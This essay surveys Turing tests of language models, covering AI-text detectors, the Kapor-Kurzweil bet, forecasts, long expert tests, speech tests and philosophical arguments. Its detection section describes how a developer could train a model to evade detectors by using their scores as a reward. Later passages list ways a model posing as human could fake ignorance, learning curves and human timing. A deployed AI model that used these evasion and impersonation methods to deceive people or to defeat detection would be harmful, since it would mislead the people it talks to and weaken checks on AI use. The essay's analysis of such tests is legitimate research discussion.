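Zhao and colleagues found a similar improvement between model generations. When asked to find the human's answer, GPT-4 usually chose the model's, because it took the longer answer to be human. GPT-5 associated typing errors with people, and dense punctuation and repetition with machines, and was right about 85% of the time. But its explanations only partly matched the features that predicted its choices. People were less accurate than GPT-5 but better at describing what had influenced them. An AI judge's stated reasons may therefore be an imperfect guide to spotting a model.

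Small models remain poor judges. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, people were 72% accurate at telling whether other participants were human or machine, while the models were 47% accurate, mainly because they called too many participants human. The largest of those models had about 20 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems have.

### Statistical detection

GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, was the best judge in Hager and colleagues' comparison. It identified the human in 89% of pairs when it saw only the witnesses' messages. Programs of this type estimate how predictable each word is to a language model. Text written by a model tends to be more predictable to other models than text written by a person.

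GPTZero was about equally accurate whether or not the witness had a persona. The persona prompt changed the features that people notice, such as slang and missing full stops, but a statistical trace of the model evidently remained. A program that compared only word frequencies could not detect it, scoring 47%, but a small language model trained on labelled transcripts scored 78%.

GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77% when it had to classify one witness at a time instead of choosing between two. It was right only 59% of the time when the machine was ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised every time. GPTZero looks for traces of a language model, which ELIZA is not. An older open-source method, DetectGPT, did no better than guessing on the same transcripts.

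Short messages are generally hard for programs that detect AI writing, but the best programs still work well on them. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared four detectors on a large collection of human and AI texts. One of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. It stayed mostly accurate on passages of under 50 words and on text that had gone through software designed to make AI writing look human. The other detectors were less reliable in these conditions.

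*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), by Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, tested how well nine open models could imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. The researchers tried prompts about style, examples of the user's writing and fine-tuning, but software could still distinguish the models' posts from real ones. The clearest differences were in emotional tone. Changes that made the posts look more human also tended to move them further from what the real person had said. This would matter when imitating a particular person, but not in an ordinary Turing test, where the witness can say anything plausible.

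A social media post is closer to a chat message than an article is, but nobody can ask its writer questions. Hager and colleagues' results are a better guide to live conversation because their transcripts come from real Turing tests. Those results suggest that statistical detection carries over well from static text to conversation, at least against models not trained to evade it.

A developer could train a model to evade a detector by using the detector's score as part of the reward. The model might learn only that detector's blind spots, so the developer would have to test it against other detectors too. Whether this is worth doing depends on the rules of the test. GPT-4.5 passed despite leaving traces that software could find, because its judges relied only on their own reading. If judges could paste each reply into a detector, a persona prompt would no longer be enough to pass.

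## Tests with expert judges and hours of questioning

Nobody appears to have trained a language model to pass as human and then tested it against expert judges with hours to question it. The models that have passed so far were only prompted to seem human, and their judges were ordinary people who asked fairly few questions. Critics are right that these tests leave out much of what should help a judge. But this doesn't show that a current model would fail a harder test, and the evidence on that is indirect.

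### The Kapor and Kurzweil bet

The best-known harder test comes from a 2002 bet, in which the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that one would. The $20,000 stake will go to a charity the winner chooses, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Kurzweil did not treat Eugene Goostman's 2014 result as a win, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

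*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet. A committee of three runs the test, one from each side of the bet and one from the middle ground. It chooses three judges and three human witnesses whom the judges don't know. Each judge interviews each witness and the computer by text for two hours apiece. One trial takes 24 hours of interviews, six of them with the computer, and a full session has at least three trials.

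All the witnesses may invent their life stories. The committee could choose experts as judges but doesn't have to. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, even one outside the body, so a judge presumably couldn't run the replies through a detector like GPTZero.

The computer must meet two conditions. First, at least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. Second, each judge ranks the four witnesses from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three people. Ranks of 4, 3 and 1, for example, have a median of 3. Apart from some unusual ties, two of the three judges must therefore find the computer more human than at least two of the people.

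Even a perfect imitation could easily fail. If the judges couldn't tell the witnesses apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the second condition 9 times in 16, or 56% of the time. If each judge also decided that only the lowest-ranked witness was a machine, any computer that met the second condition would also meet the first, so a perfect imitation would fail 44% of trials.

The rules don't specify how many of a session's trials the computer must pass. With three trials, a perfect imitation would have a 92% chance of passing at least one, a 59% chance of passing at least two and an 18% chance of passing all three. Read literally, the rules might let Kurzweil win if the computer passes only one. He can also call for sessions before 2029 if he pays for them, which would give his side more attempts. The committee may therefore have to decide how many passes are required, which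 matters as much as the quality of the machine.

If judges picked a machine as the human as often as they picked GPT-4.5 over real people, it would have better odds of passing than a perfect imitation. But it would have to keep this up for two hours with each judge, and no experiment has shown that a model can.

### What forecasters mean by an adversarial test

The forecasting site Metaculus describes a particularly strict version of the test in its question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means that the judges communicate with the AI for at least two consecutive hours. "Informed" means that all the judges and human witnesses have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to unmask the AI, while the human witnesses do their best to show that they are human.

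Expert witnesses should help the judges a great deal. In Jones and Bergen's games, a student with a dull manner could lose to a chatty machine without knowing why. An expert would know which habits look machine-like and could avoid them, or volunteer something that would be hard for a model to produce.

The pass mark is low, though. At least half of the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, that means ranking it above at least one of them. If the judges ranked all six at random, they would put the AI last one time in six. The AI could still pass if half of the judges put it last, so they could be three times better than chance at spotting it. This test has tougher judges than the Kapor and Kurzweil bet, but the ranking the AI needs is much lower.

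Another Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, includes a two-hour adversarial test in which the judges have instructions to ask interesting and difficult questions. Participants can also send images and audio files, which gives the judges more ways to identify a model. They could ask about a photograph or request a voice message.

A combined forecast from 175 people put the long, informed, adversarial pass in May 2029. On the bet, 524 forecasters gave an 85% chance of a pass before 2030 in Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). These estimates change as people update them, and different people answered the two questions. Still, an estimate of May 2029 suggests a chance only somewhat above 50% by the end of that year, well below 85%. One possible reason for the gap is that someone has to organise a test before an AI can pass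 it. The rules of the bet provide for a final session in 2029, but nobody has to run the other test.

### Calls for harder tests

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, argues in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that GPT-4.5's result shows only that people are easy to fool briefly. He says it doesn't show that a machine could fool "a trained judge for hours". He made a similar argument in 2014 about the chatbot Goostman, whose constant changes of subject become obvious to anyone who understands how the program works. This is a plausible reason to expect experts to do better, but he doesn't test it on a language model.

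Marcus also proposed a "comprehension challenge" and offered to bet that no 2025 system would come close to human performance on it. A machine would watch something like a new television episode and answer questions about it. The organisers would have to keep writing new questions, because reviews and summaries appear online within hours of a broadcast. He thought a proper version might cost $25 million to $50 million, and nobody has run it. Even if he was right, that wouldn't settle whether a model could fool an expert by text, since the model could claim not to have seen the programme.

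*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, by three computer scientists at Ariel University in Israel, proposes a Turing test with longer conversations, judges experienced in detecting language models, and payment for correct verdicts. The human witness might also be an expert, such as a software engineer. Witnesses might have to build a website or place an online order, and both sides could use the internet and other AI systems. But a person who relied on an AI for every answer would be a poor example of human behaviour to compare the machine with.

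Their own experiment was much more modest. In the "simple" version, judges chatted for two minutes with one witness, always an AI. The "enhanced" version had two witnesses and lasted five minutes. In this version, the researchers also gave participants a short quiz on the instructions and paid both the judge and the human witness an extra $0.50 if the judge was right. When a prompt asked the model to behave like a person, judges were right in 18 of 41 simple games (44%) and 22 of 31 enhanced games (71%). Without that prompt, they were right in 68% of simple games and 93% of enhanced games.

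These results don't show that more time or money caused the difference, because the researchers changed several things at once. The two accuracy figures also aren't directly comparable, because a judge who always answered "AI" would have scored 100% in the simple version, while the enhanced version forced a choice between two witnesses. The model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has about one billion parameters, compared with 405 billion for the LLaMa model in Jones and Bergen's tests. It still beat real people in 9 of 31 games, even though judges had a financial reason to try.

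The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, was the closest thing to a regular test with expert judges. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* describes its judges as experts, but *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* repeats complaints that they were untrained and rushed. Games lasted 5 to 25 minutes. The organisers offered $25,000 for a program that fooled half of the judges by text, and no program won it. The contest ended before modern language models arrived, so its results are little evidence of how they would do.

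For future tests, Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology, paying judges for accuracy, and letting them practise with feedback.

### Why longer tests should be harder

Some people who follow AI expect that a model could pass a two-hour Turing test and still fail one lasting a hundred hours. One reason is that a longer test gives the model more chances to give itself away. Suppose each answer has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. In the fifteen-minute games, the median conversation had 22 messages, so each witness gave about 11 answers. At that pace, a witness would give about 88 answers in two hours and 4,400 in a hundred.

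| How often an answer gives the model away | At least once in 15 minutes | In 2 hours | In 100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20 | 43% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 59% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% | 99% |

A flaw that appears once in 1,000 answers would rarely show up in two hours of questioning but would almost certainly appear in a hundred hours. The machine's chance of being caught is somewhat lower than the chance of the flaw appearing, because the judge has to notice it and people also give odd answers. Still, passing a fifteen-minute test is weak evidence that a machine would pass a much longer one.

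A second problem is keeping an invented life consistent. If a witness mentions 20 facts about itself in fifteen minutes, there are 190 pairs of facts that might conflict. At the same rate, two hours would produce 160 facts and 12,720 pairs. An honest human witness can mostly rely on remembering what happened, but a model has to check each new detail against everything it has already made up. Even if it rereads the whole chat before each reply, it may miss a conflict between two statements made far apart.

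A hundred hours of questioning would also stretch over days or weeks. Between sessions, the witness would have to sleep, go about its day and come back with something to say about it. People who talk for that long develop shared jokes, grudges and a sense of what the other person finds boring.

A judge could also test how the witnesses learn by teaching both an invented card game and seeing how they play after ten hours. A person would probably start badly, improve with practice and keep some bad habits. A model's underlying numbers normally stay fixed during a conversation, so it can learn only from the text in front of it, including any notes it keeps. It might understand the rules immediately and then hardly improve. To pass, it would need to either learn the way people do or fake a believable learning curve.

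The available experiments neither confirm nor refute these arguments. Both language models passed the fifteen-minute tests, in which judges who exchanged more messages with the witnesses were no more accurate. But those conversations differed only somewhat in length, and all were far shorter than two hours.

*A Rigorous Turing Test* reports a test without a time limit that an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, failed. Judges at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand identified the model in 36 of 37 games, whereas men posing as women fooled the judge in 21 of 37. This might seem to show that judges can identify a model if they have enough time.

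*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* attributes this result to the longer conversations, but the study's analysis found no effect of duration on accuracy. That analysis couldn't have revealed much about the games against the computer, because judges made only one mistake in them. The games between people are more informative, because judges spent a median of 24 minutes on them, twice as long as on the games against the computer, and still did no better than guessing.

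The prompt is a more likely explanation for the model's failure. The researchers told GPT-4-Turbo to answer "in formal language" in up to two sentences and rarely ask questions back, almost the opposite of Jones and Bergen's successful persona. The judges at Canterbury were not experts either, since the researchers excluded people from computer science and philosophy. The study shows that ordinary people can reliably catch an older model that writes formally, but not that experts would catch a newer one built to pass the test.

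Unlimited time does remove one trick, which is for a machine to give long or slow replies so that the judge can ask fewer questions. This could matter a lot in a five-minute game, but hardly at all in a hundred-hour one.

### Questions that people find easy

Sceptics often claim an expert would win quickly by setting a task that people find easy and models can't do. In early 2025, for example, a judge could catch some models by asking "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" The answer is nine, but a model might reply "8" and insist it had checked. Text puzzles about shapes and positions were another popular suggestion.

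A question like this is useful when people and machines have very different error rates. Suppose 5% of people get it wrong, perhaps because they are careless, and a model gets it wrong half the time. A wrong answer is then ten times as likely to come from the model. If a newer model gets it wrong only 1% of the time, a wrong answer is five times as likely to come from a person, but a judge who knows only the older model's error rate would still take it as evidence of a machine.

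This has happened to many of the tasks people named in 2024. Models that work through a problem before replying now handle word counts and many of the old puzzles easily. There may still be simple text questions that the best models fail, but no published Turing test has shown that experts can use them to identify a model. Any such question would also become much less useful once developers heard about it. Tasks that test learning, or consistency over many hours, look like better candidates because a model couldn't learn to pass them from one more piece of training data. This is mostly a guess, since nobody has yet tried them in a Turing test.

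A purpose-built model must also hide what it can do. Bergen points out in UC San Diego's article that AI can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. In a two-hour interview, an expert could ask about contract law, bread, football and organic chemistry, and the model would have to stay believably ignorant throughout.

An expert judge could also set ten sums of increasing difficulty and check whether the witness slows down and makes more mistakes on the harder ones, as people usually do. A fixed typing delay wouldn't imitate this, so the model, or the software around it, would have to predict how long a particular sort of person takes and where that person tends to make mistakes.

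Pleading ignorance works well for the persona of an introverted 19-year-old in a five-minute test. It would be riskier in the Kapor and Kurzweil bet, where each judge compares the machine with three people who have also talked for two hours. Someone who answered "idk" for two hours might be human, but probably wouldn't rank above two of those three people.

### Speech

A voice conversation gives a judge more evidence than a text conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, tested nine systems that take in speech and reply in speech, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They recorded people talking to each system in English or Chinese, usually for 20 to 60 seconds. Listeners on a public website then judged whether the second speaker was human.

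The 397 listeners made 2,968 judgements. They mistook the speech systems for people between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, and identified real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

The systems were rated close to people on logic and memory of the conversation. They lost mainly because of how they sounded, with overly regular rhythm, misplaced stress and few hesitations or breaths. They were also too formal, and agreed and apologised too much. Among four systems that had also taken a separate reasoning test, scores on it had almost no correlation (0.05) with how often listeners took the systems for human, though four systems are too few to establish much.

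Li and colleagues made the task easier for the systems in some ways. They removed recordings in which a system revealed that it was a machine, evened out the pauses between speakers, and left out many human conversations with interruptions, which the systems couldn't imitate well. The listeners also couldn't ask questions. But the systems had only brief instructions to play a friend or a taxi driver, and nobody had trained them to pass.

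Familiarity with AI seemed to help in this test. The most familiar listeners were right 79% of the time, against 64% for the least familiar, whereas Jones and Bergen found no such advantage in text. Perhaps regular users recognise synthetic voices, while a short typed message contains fewer clues. Newer systems may have removed some of the vocal clues, as the 48% result in Tavus's one-minute video calls suggests, but nobody seems to have tested a voice system with expert judges for two hours.

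## Whether passing would show understanding or thought

Passing a long, hard Turing test would be good evidence that a machine was intelligent and fairly good evidence that it understood the conversation, but very little evidence that it was conscious. Language models' passes so far support weaker conclusions, because most judges made small talk and the models gave very short answers. The best-known philosophical objections show that a pass can't prove intelligence, but it can still be evidence.

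### Intelligence, understanding and consciousness

People who write about the Turing test often use "think", "understand" and "be intelligent" as if they meant the same thing. Turing did too. He asked whether machines can think but put "intelligence" in his paper's title. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) found only two other places in Turing's paper where Turing used "intelligence" or "intelligent".

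In this debate, intelligence usually means the possession of thought or reason, as the philosopher Ned Block puts it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Even a slow pupil is intelligent in this sense, which has nothing to do with being cleverer than other people. Understanding is grasping what something means. Someone who understands "the kettle is on" knows what kettles are and what would make the sentence true. Consciousness is having experiences, such as feeling pain or tasting salt. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have one of these without the others.

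In an earlier paper, Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, sets out three claims that can't all be true:

- anything that passes the Turing test can think
- current language models pass it
- current language models are "stochastic parrots", which put words together by probability and don't think

People who call for harder tests doubt that the models have really passed. Block and others deny that passing implies thinking. Anyone who accepts that the models have passed and that passing implies thinking must conclude that the models think.

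Turing claimed only that doing well in the game would be enough to show that a machine thinks, not that every thinking machine would do well. He agreed that a machine might lose because what it did, though it deserved to be called thinking, was very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but thought that if some machine did play well, the objection wouldn't matter.

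### Other minds and the oral examination

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and that the same is true of other people, since nobody can feel anyone else's thoughts. He wrote that instead of arguing about this all the time, we follow a polite convention that everyone thinks. He wanted us to extend this convention to any machine that can talk as well as a person can.

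One reply is that our evidence that other people think goes beyond what they say. They have brains like ours, and they learned the word "pain" by being hurt, as we did. A language model shares neither with us, and its developers trained it on human talk, so we should expect it to talk like someone who thinks even if it doesn't think.

This reply is reasonable, but it can't justify a rule that only things built like us can think. Block imagines that we meet Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds process information quite differently from ours. Block says that denying their intelligence for that reason would be "crude human chauvinism". A similar brain is some evidence of a mind, but we could have good evidence without one.

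Turing's better argument is a comparison with oral examinations, which examiners use to find out whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the witness has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness answers that it wouldn't scan, which is correct, because the line would be a syllable short. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan. The witness says that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

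Each question here depends on the previous answer, so a student who had memorised a few remarks about the poem would soon run out of them. If a machine could answer questions like these on many subjects, most people would say that it understood those subjects, and they would have good reason to, in the everyday sense of the word.

However, a model's explanation of what it did may not give the real reason. Rapaport describes how the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation. It replied that the text was about Vera Sós and that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport wondered whether this was a true explanation or just more text that sounded plausible. He compares it with the behaviour of some patients who, after surgery to disconnect the two halves of their brain, confidently invent reasons for things they have done.

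This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how a model reached a decision, but a smaller one for Turing's examiner, who wants to know whether the witness can tell what scans. The answer "It wouldn't scan" is good evidence that the witness can, even if the witness never considered "a spring day" while writing the poem.

### How strong the evidence is

The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976 that we should treat a pass as inductive evidence of thought, not as a definition or proof of it. We would infer thought from the machine's performance, as we do with people, and might change our minds if we learned more. He also objected to Turing's remark that "Can machines think?" is too meaningless to discuss. According to the computer scientist Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Moor pointed out that the game would interest nobody if it had no connection with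 our ordinary idea of thinking.

Douglas Stalker replied in 1978 that a better explanation for a pass was that the machine was following a program. Moor answered that intelligence explained it at least as well. Both explanations could be true. Rapaport notes that a person writing an essay is also firing neurons. To show that a machine wasn't thinking, Stalker would need to show that it was following the wrong kind of program.

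The strength of Moor's evidence depends on how easily an unthinking machine could pass. Suppose a thinking machine would pass the test 60% of the time. If an unthinking one would pass 1% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the machine thinks by 60. If an unthinking one would pass 40% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

A single win is therefore weak evidence that a program can think. GPT-4.5 with its persona won only about three times as often as ELIZA, which nobody believes can think. The difference is clear over hundreds of games, but it shows only that the more successful program isn't ELIZA. Block suggests that people are gullible enough for a more complex but equally mindless program to fool almost any judge.

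The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that a mindless program would have no chance of passing a properly run test. In *Can Machines Think?* (1985), he argued that a few unrestricted questions probe a vast range of abilities, because the machine's builders can't know which questions are coming. One of his examples is a joke in which a genie grants an Irishman two wishes. The Irishman asks for a pint of Guinness, finds that the glass refills itself as he drinks, and uses his second wish to ask for another one. The judge asks the witness to explain the joke and say whether anything in it is funny or sad. A good answer requires some knowledge of wishes, beer and human foolishness, and the judge could have asked about anything else.

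Dennett also described how a quick test can go wrong. Suppose we call a city great if a visitor on any given day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. The test works well because a city with all of those almost certainly has other museums, theatres and restaurants. But a small town could get onto the list by hiring some musicians, ten basketball players and a chef, and renting a cheap Rembrandt.

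A developer who builds a model to pass the Turing test is in the same position as the small town. Dennett thought nobody could cheat this way at the Turing test, because the builders would have to prepare for every possible question. His argument is good when the judge asks varied questions and the witness has to answer them. It applies much less to the games that models have passed, in which few judges tested knowledge or reasoning. A witness playing a bored 19-year-old could answer the joke about the Irishman with "lol", and the judge would learn very little. Language models can explain jokes like this one, but a judge would find that out more easily by asking an ordinary assistant.

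### Block's table of replies

According to Shieber, people who reject the Turing test think that intelligence is like a cold, while people who accept it think that intelligence is like fluency in a language. A schoolboy can fake a cold, because having a cold means having a germ as well as a cough. But if he talks to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say that he is only pretending to be fluent.

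In 1981 Block used an imaginary machine to try to show that intelligence could be faked. Its programmers list every message a judge could type, then a sensible reply to each, then every message the judge could type next, and so on until they have covered an hour of conversation. To keep the replies consistent, they write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. During the test, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

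The machine would respond sensibly whatever the judge typed, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, one of the programmers would have thought of the pun years earlier. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other's board.

Block accepts that a machine made by people could have intelligence of its own if it had general methods for learning and solving problems. He says his machine is stupid because it only looks things up in a table, and that it would be just as stupid if the table had come into being by accident, without programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it.

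The table would have to be enormous. If the judge can choose among 10¹² (a trillion) sensible messages at each turn, the table needs 10¹² replies for the first turn. Each first message can be followed by any of 10¹² second messages, so the table needs 10²⁴ replies for the second turn, and the number grows by another factor of 10¹² with every turn.

| Messages from the judge | Replies needed for the last one | Comparison |
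| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 (a typical five-minute game) | 10⁴⁸ | About 1% of the number of atoms in the Earth |
| 8 | 10⁹⁶ | Far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe |
| 11 (a typical fifteen-minute game) | 10¹³² | More than the 10¹²⁰ bits that physicists estimate the universe could hold |

Block's own estimate for an hour is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replies that his argument doesn't require anyone to build the machine, only that the idea of it contains no contradiction. He is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything. If someone defined a bachelor as a man who lives alone, we could refute the definition by imagining a married man who lives alone, whether or not such a man existed. Likewise, one imaginable machine that replies sensibly without being intelligent is enough to refute this definition of intelligence.

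Block is right about this, but few people impressed by a pass rely on a definition. They want to know whether a real machine that passes is intelligent. Shieber answers that question in two steps. He first argues that a sample of conversations can show a general capacity. If a machine could respond sensibly in fewer than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing so in at least 75 out of 100 chosen at random would be less than 1 in 500. For at least 750 out of 1,000, the chance would be about 1 in 10²⁷.

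The second step is about storage. A machine that relies on memory needs a table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, and the universe can store only a limited amount of information. Shieber starts with a generous limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about one bit of information per letter, or five per word, so a table of that size could cover conversations of only about 670 letters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of normal speech. Even if the limit were a thousand orders of magnitude higher, the table could cover only about 800 words.

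The speed of light further limits a lookup table, because a larger store takes longer to search. Taking this into account, Shieber (2014) calculates in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* that a machine could last about 27 seconds in a spoken test. A machine with a radius of one mile and a realistic storage density would last less than six seconds, or about 19 words.

So a machine that passes a test of reasonable length can't be doing it by looking up every reply. Turing may have had a similar answer to this objection in mind. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, his 1952 radio remarks suggest one based on the practical limits of storage. *Behaviorism and psychologism* responds to Block differently, arguing that his machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows its lack of intelligence.

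Shieber claims only that Block's machine is no reason to deny that passing is sufficient for intelligence, not that he has shown it is sufficient. His first step also needs a fair sample of possible conversations. Judges who ask what the witness did today, what it studies and whether it is a bot sample only a tiny, very predictable part of that range. A machine could do well on those questions without having the general capacity that Shieber's argument requires.

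Block also mentions a more practical machine that combines a fairly small table with a set of tricks like ELIZA's. He points out that many people would do badly in a long Turing test because they would get bored, misread questions or ramble, so a machine that only had to match them could make many mistakes and still pass. This machine illustrates what a weak judge might miss better than the full table does. The chatbot Eugene Goostman worked roughly this way.

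### Whether a language model resembles the table

Language models are too small to be the giant look-up tables that critics sometimes describe. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed with a persona, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. By Shieber's measure, a complete table of that size could cover only eight or nine words of conversation.

The parameters couldn't even hold the model's training text. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves less than half a bit of storage for each. A token is about four letters long, so at one bit per letter it carries roughly four bits of information. Models memorise some passages word for word, especially ones that appear often in the training text. But to predict the rest, a model has to find patterns that apply to many different texts and use them on sentences nobody has written before.

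A language model therefore lacks the giant table that makes Block's machine stupid. This removes one reason to deny that the model is intelligent, but it doesn't prove that it is, since ELIZA has no giant table either. Block says that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, and admits that he can't say much more about it. A model might have rich processing for grammar and arithmetic but rely on shallow associations for something else.

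Answering Block's question about a real model would mean examining how it works, or testing whether it can do things that shallow associations wouldn't allow. A Turing test is a poor way to do either, because many different processes could produce the same few plausible words about a breakup. But Block's argument helps critics less than many of them assume. They would have to show that a model's processing is too simple, and saying "it only predicts the next word" doesn't show that, because predicting the next word of a proof may require following the proof.

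### The Chinese room

Block's machine is simple. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) holds that no machine of this general kind could think, a view Block has argued against. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the characters, by shape alone, with other characters, which he copies out and passes back. The rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's.

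Searle says he still wouldn't understand a word. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, so a computer can't understand Chinese just by running a program either. If he is right, no Turing test could show that a computer understands anything, however long it lasted and however expert the judges were.

The most common objection, called the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the rules and the writing, understands Chinese. Similarly, a Chinese speaker understands Chinese even though no single neuron in their brain does.

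Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the systems reply say that this begs the question. If the rules amount to a mind that understands Chinese, memorising them might put a second mind in Searle's head, and we would learn nothing about it by asking Searle whether he understands.

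Searle's story seems convincing partly because we picture a man with a rule book answering questions at a normal speed. LLaMa-3.1-405B does about 800 billion multiplications and additions for each token it produces. A man who did one a second would need about 26,000 years to produce a single token. Searle could fairly reply that slowness doesn't change the principle. But we can't picture anything like the process he describes, which is a good reason to distrust our sense that we can see there is no understanding in the room. Block reports that the philosopher William Lycan made a similar point about brains. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see molecules bouncing around and might think it absurd that they had anything to do with experience.

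Searle also points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, so a simulation of understanding needn't understand anything. But a simulation of a calculator does calculate, so Searle needs a reason beyond the Chinese room thought experiment to think that understanding is more like rain than like arithmetic.

A simpler worry about meaning doesn't depend on the room. A model trained only on text learns how words relate to one another, while most people also learn how words relate to things like kettles and rain. In his 2025 paper, Rapaport uses "semantics" only for links between a system and the outside world, and concludes that language models don't deal with semantics. For example, if GPT-4.5 followed its prompt and guessed at the weather, its answer had no connection with the actual weather.

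This doesn't settle the matter, since a person can understand the word "rain" while lying about whether it is raining, and people blind from birth learn a great deal about colour from what others say. But it suggests that understanding comes in degrees. A model could understand the rules of chess about as well as anyone but have a poorer grasp of what it is like to be wet and cold.

Searle's argument is about understanding, so it doesn't show that a machine couldn't solve problems or reason well enough to be useful, and he can accept that the room's answers are excellent. He replies to Turing's point about other minds that the issue is what we are saying about other people when we say they understand things, not how we know that they do. The distinction is fair, but it makes his view very hard to test, because no behaviour could count against it.

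### Why an intelligent machine might fail

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that the test is too hard in one respect. He imagines an island where the only flying things anyone has seen are seagulls. Two philosophers there propose to count an object as flying if people watching it on radar can't tell it from a seagull. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail this test because it detects seagulls rather than flight, although anything that passed would certainly be able to fly.

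French thought that the Turing test detects people in the same way. A judge could ask witnesses to rate how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star. People roughly agree on the answers, although nobody taught them. The answers come from a huge number of half-conscious associations that people pick up by living in a human body and a human culture. French concluded that a judge could detect a machine without that kind of life, however intelligent it was.

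Language models have made part of this argument look wrong. Many of the associations are reflected in what people have written, so a machine can learn them from text. In 2001 the computer scientist Peter Turney showed that a simple program could answer some of French's rating questions reasonably using only statistics from web pages. A modern language model has never eaten cereal, but it has learned far more than Turney's program about which names sound silly.

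French's other conclusion, that an intelligent machine could fail because it isn't human, is still correct, and ordinary assistant models are close to an example. GPT-4.5 usually lost without a persona, and nobody would say that a paragraph telling it to use slang made it more intelligent. We can therefore infer little about a machine's intelligence from a failure unless we know why it failed.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that the test sets the wrong goal, because it rewards machines for deceiving people and for hiding anything they do better than a person. They thought researchers should build machines that add to what people can do, not artificial people. The later history of AI supports them, since the most useful language models are assistants that fail the test.

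One possible defence is that deceiving someone well takes intelligence. A spy has to know what the other side believes, remember what she has told them and guess what they will ask next. A machine that did this for hours against expert judges would show impressive abilities, but how much credit it deserved would depend on who had planned the deception.

### Passing as social competence

Sociologists used imitation games for years before language models could play them. In their version, a member of one group pretends to belong to another, and members of the second group try to catch the impostor. Segersven and Henttonen, who ran the Finnish test, come from this tradition. They think a pass shows that a machine can present itself as a credible member of a particular social world, not that it can think in general. They also think this is a real competence, and that critics underrate it when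 they call it mere surface mimicry.

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, though he couldn't do their research himself. In a 2006 experiment, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine other researchers in the field tried to tell whose answers were whose. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins as the physicist.

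Collins calls this ability interactional expertise, which is fluency in a field's language without the skill to do the work. His fluency was real, since he could follow an argument about detectors, notice when it was weak and explain why. He couldn't have built a detector, but the test wasn't meant to show that he could.

This seems to be the most useful way to describe what a model does when it passes. The model has shown that it can talk like a certain kind of person to a certain kind of judge, which is difficult and has practical consequences. This description also explains why a model might pass among students and fail among rock climbers. But the comparison with Collins has limits. We already knew that he could think, and we know that he learned the subject through years of conversation. We are still trying to find out whether a model's talk comes from anything like his understanding.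 A five-minute chat about lectures and lunch also requires much less expertise than answering questions about gravitational waves.

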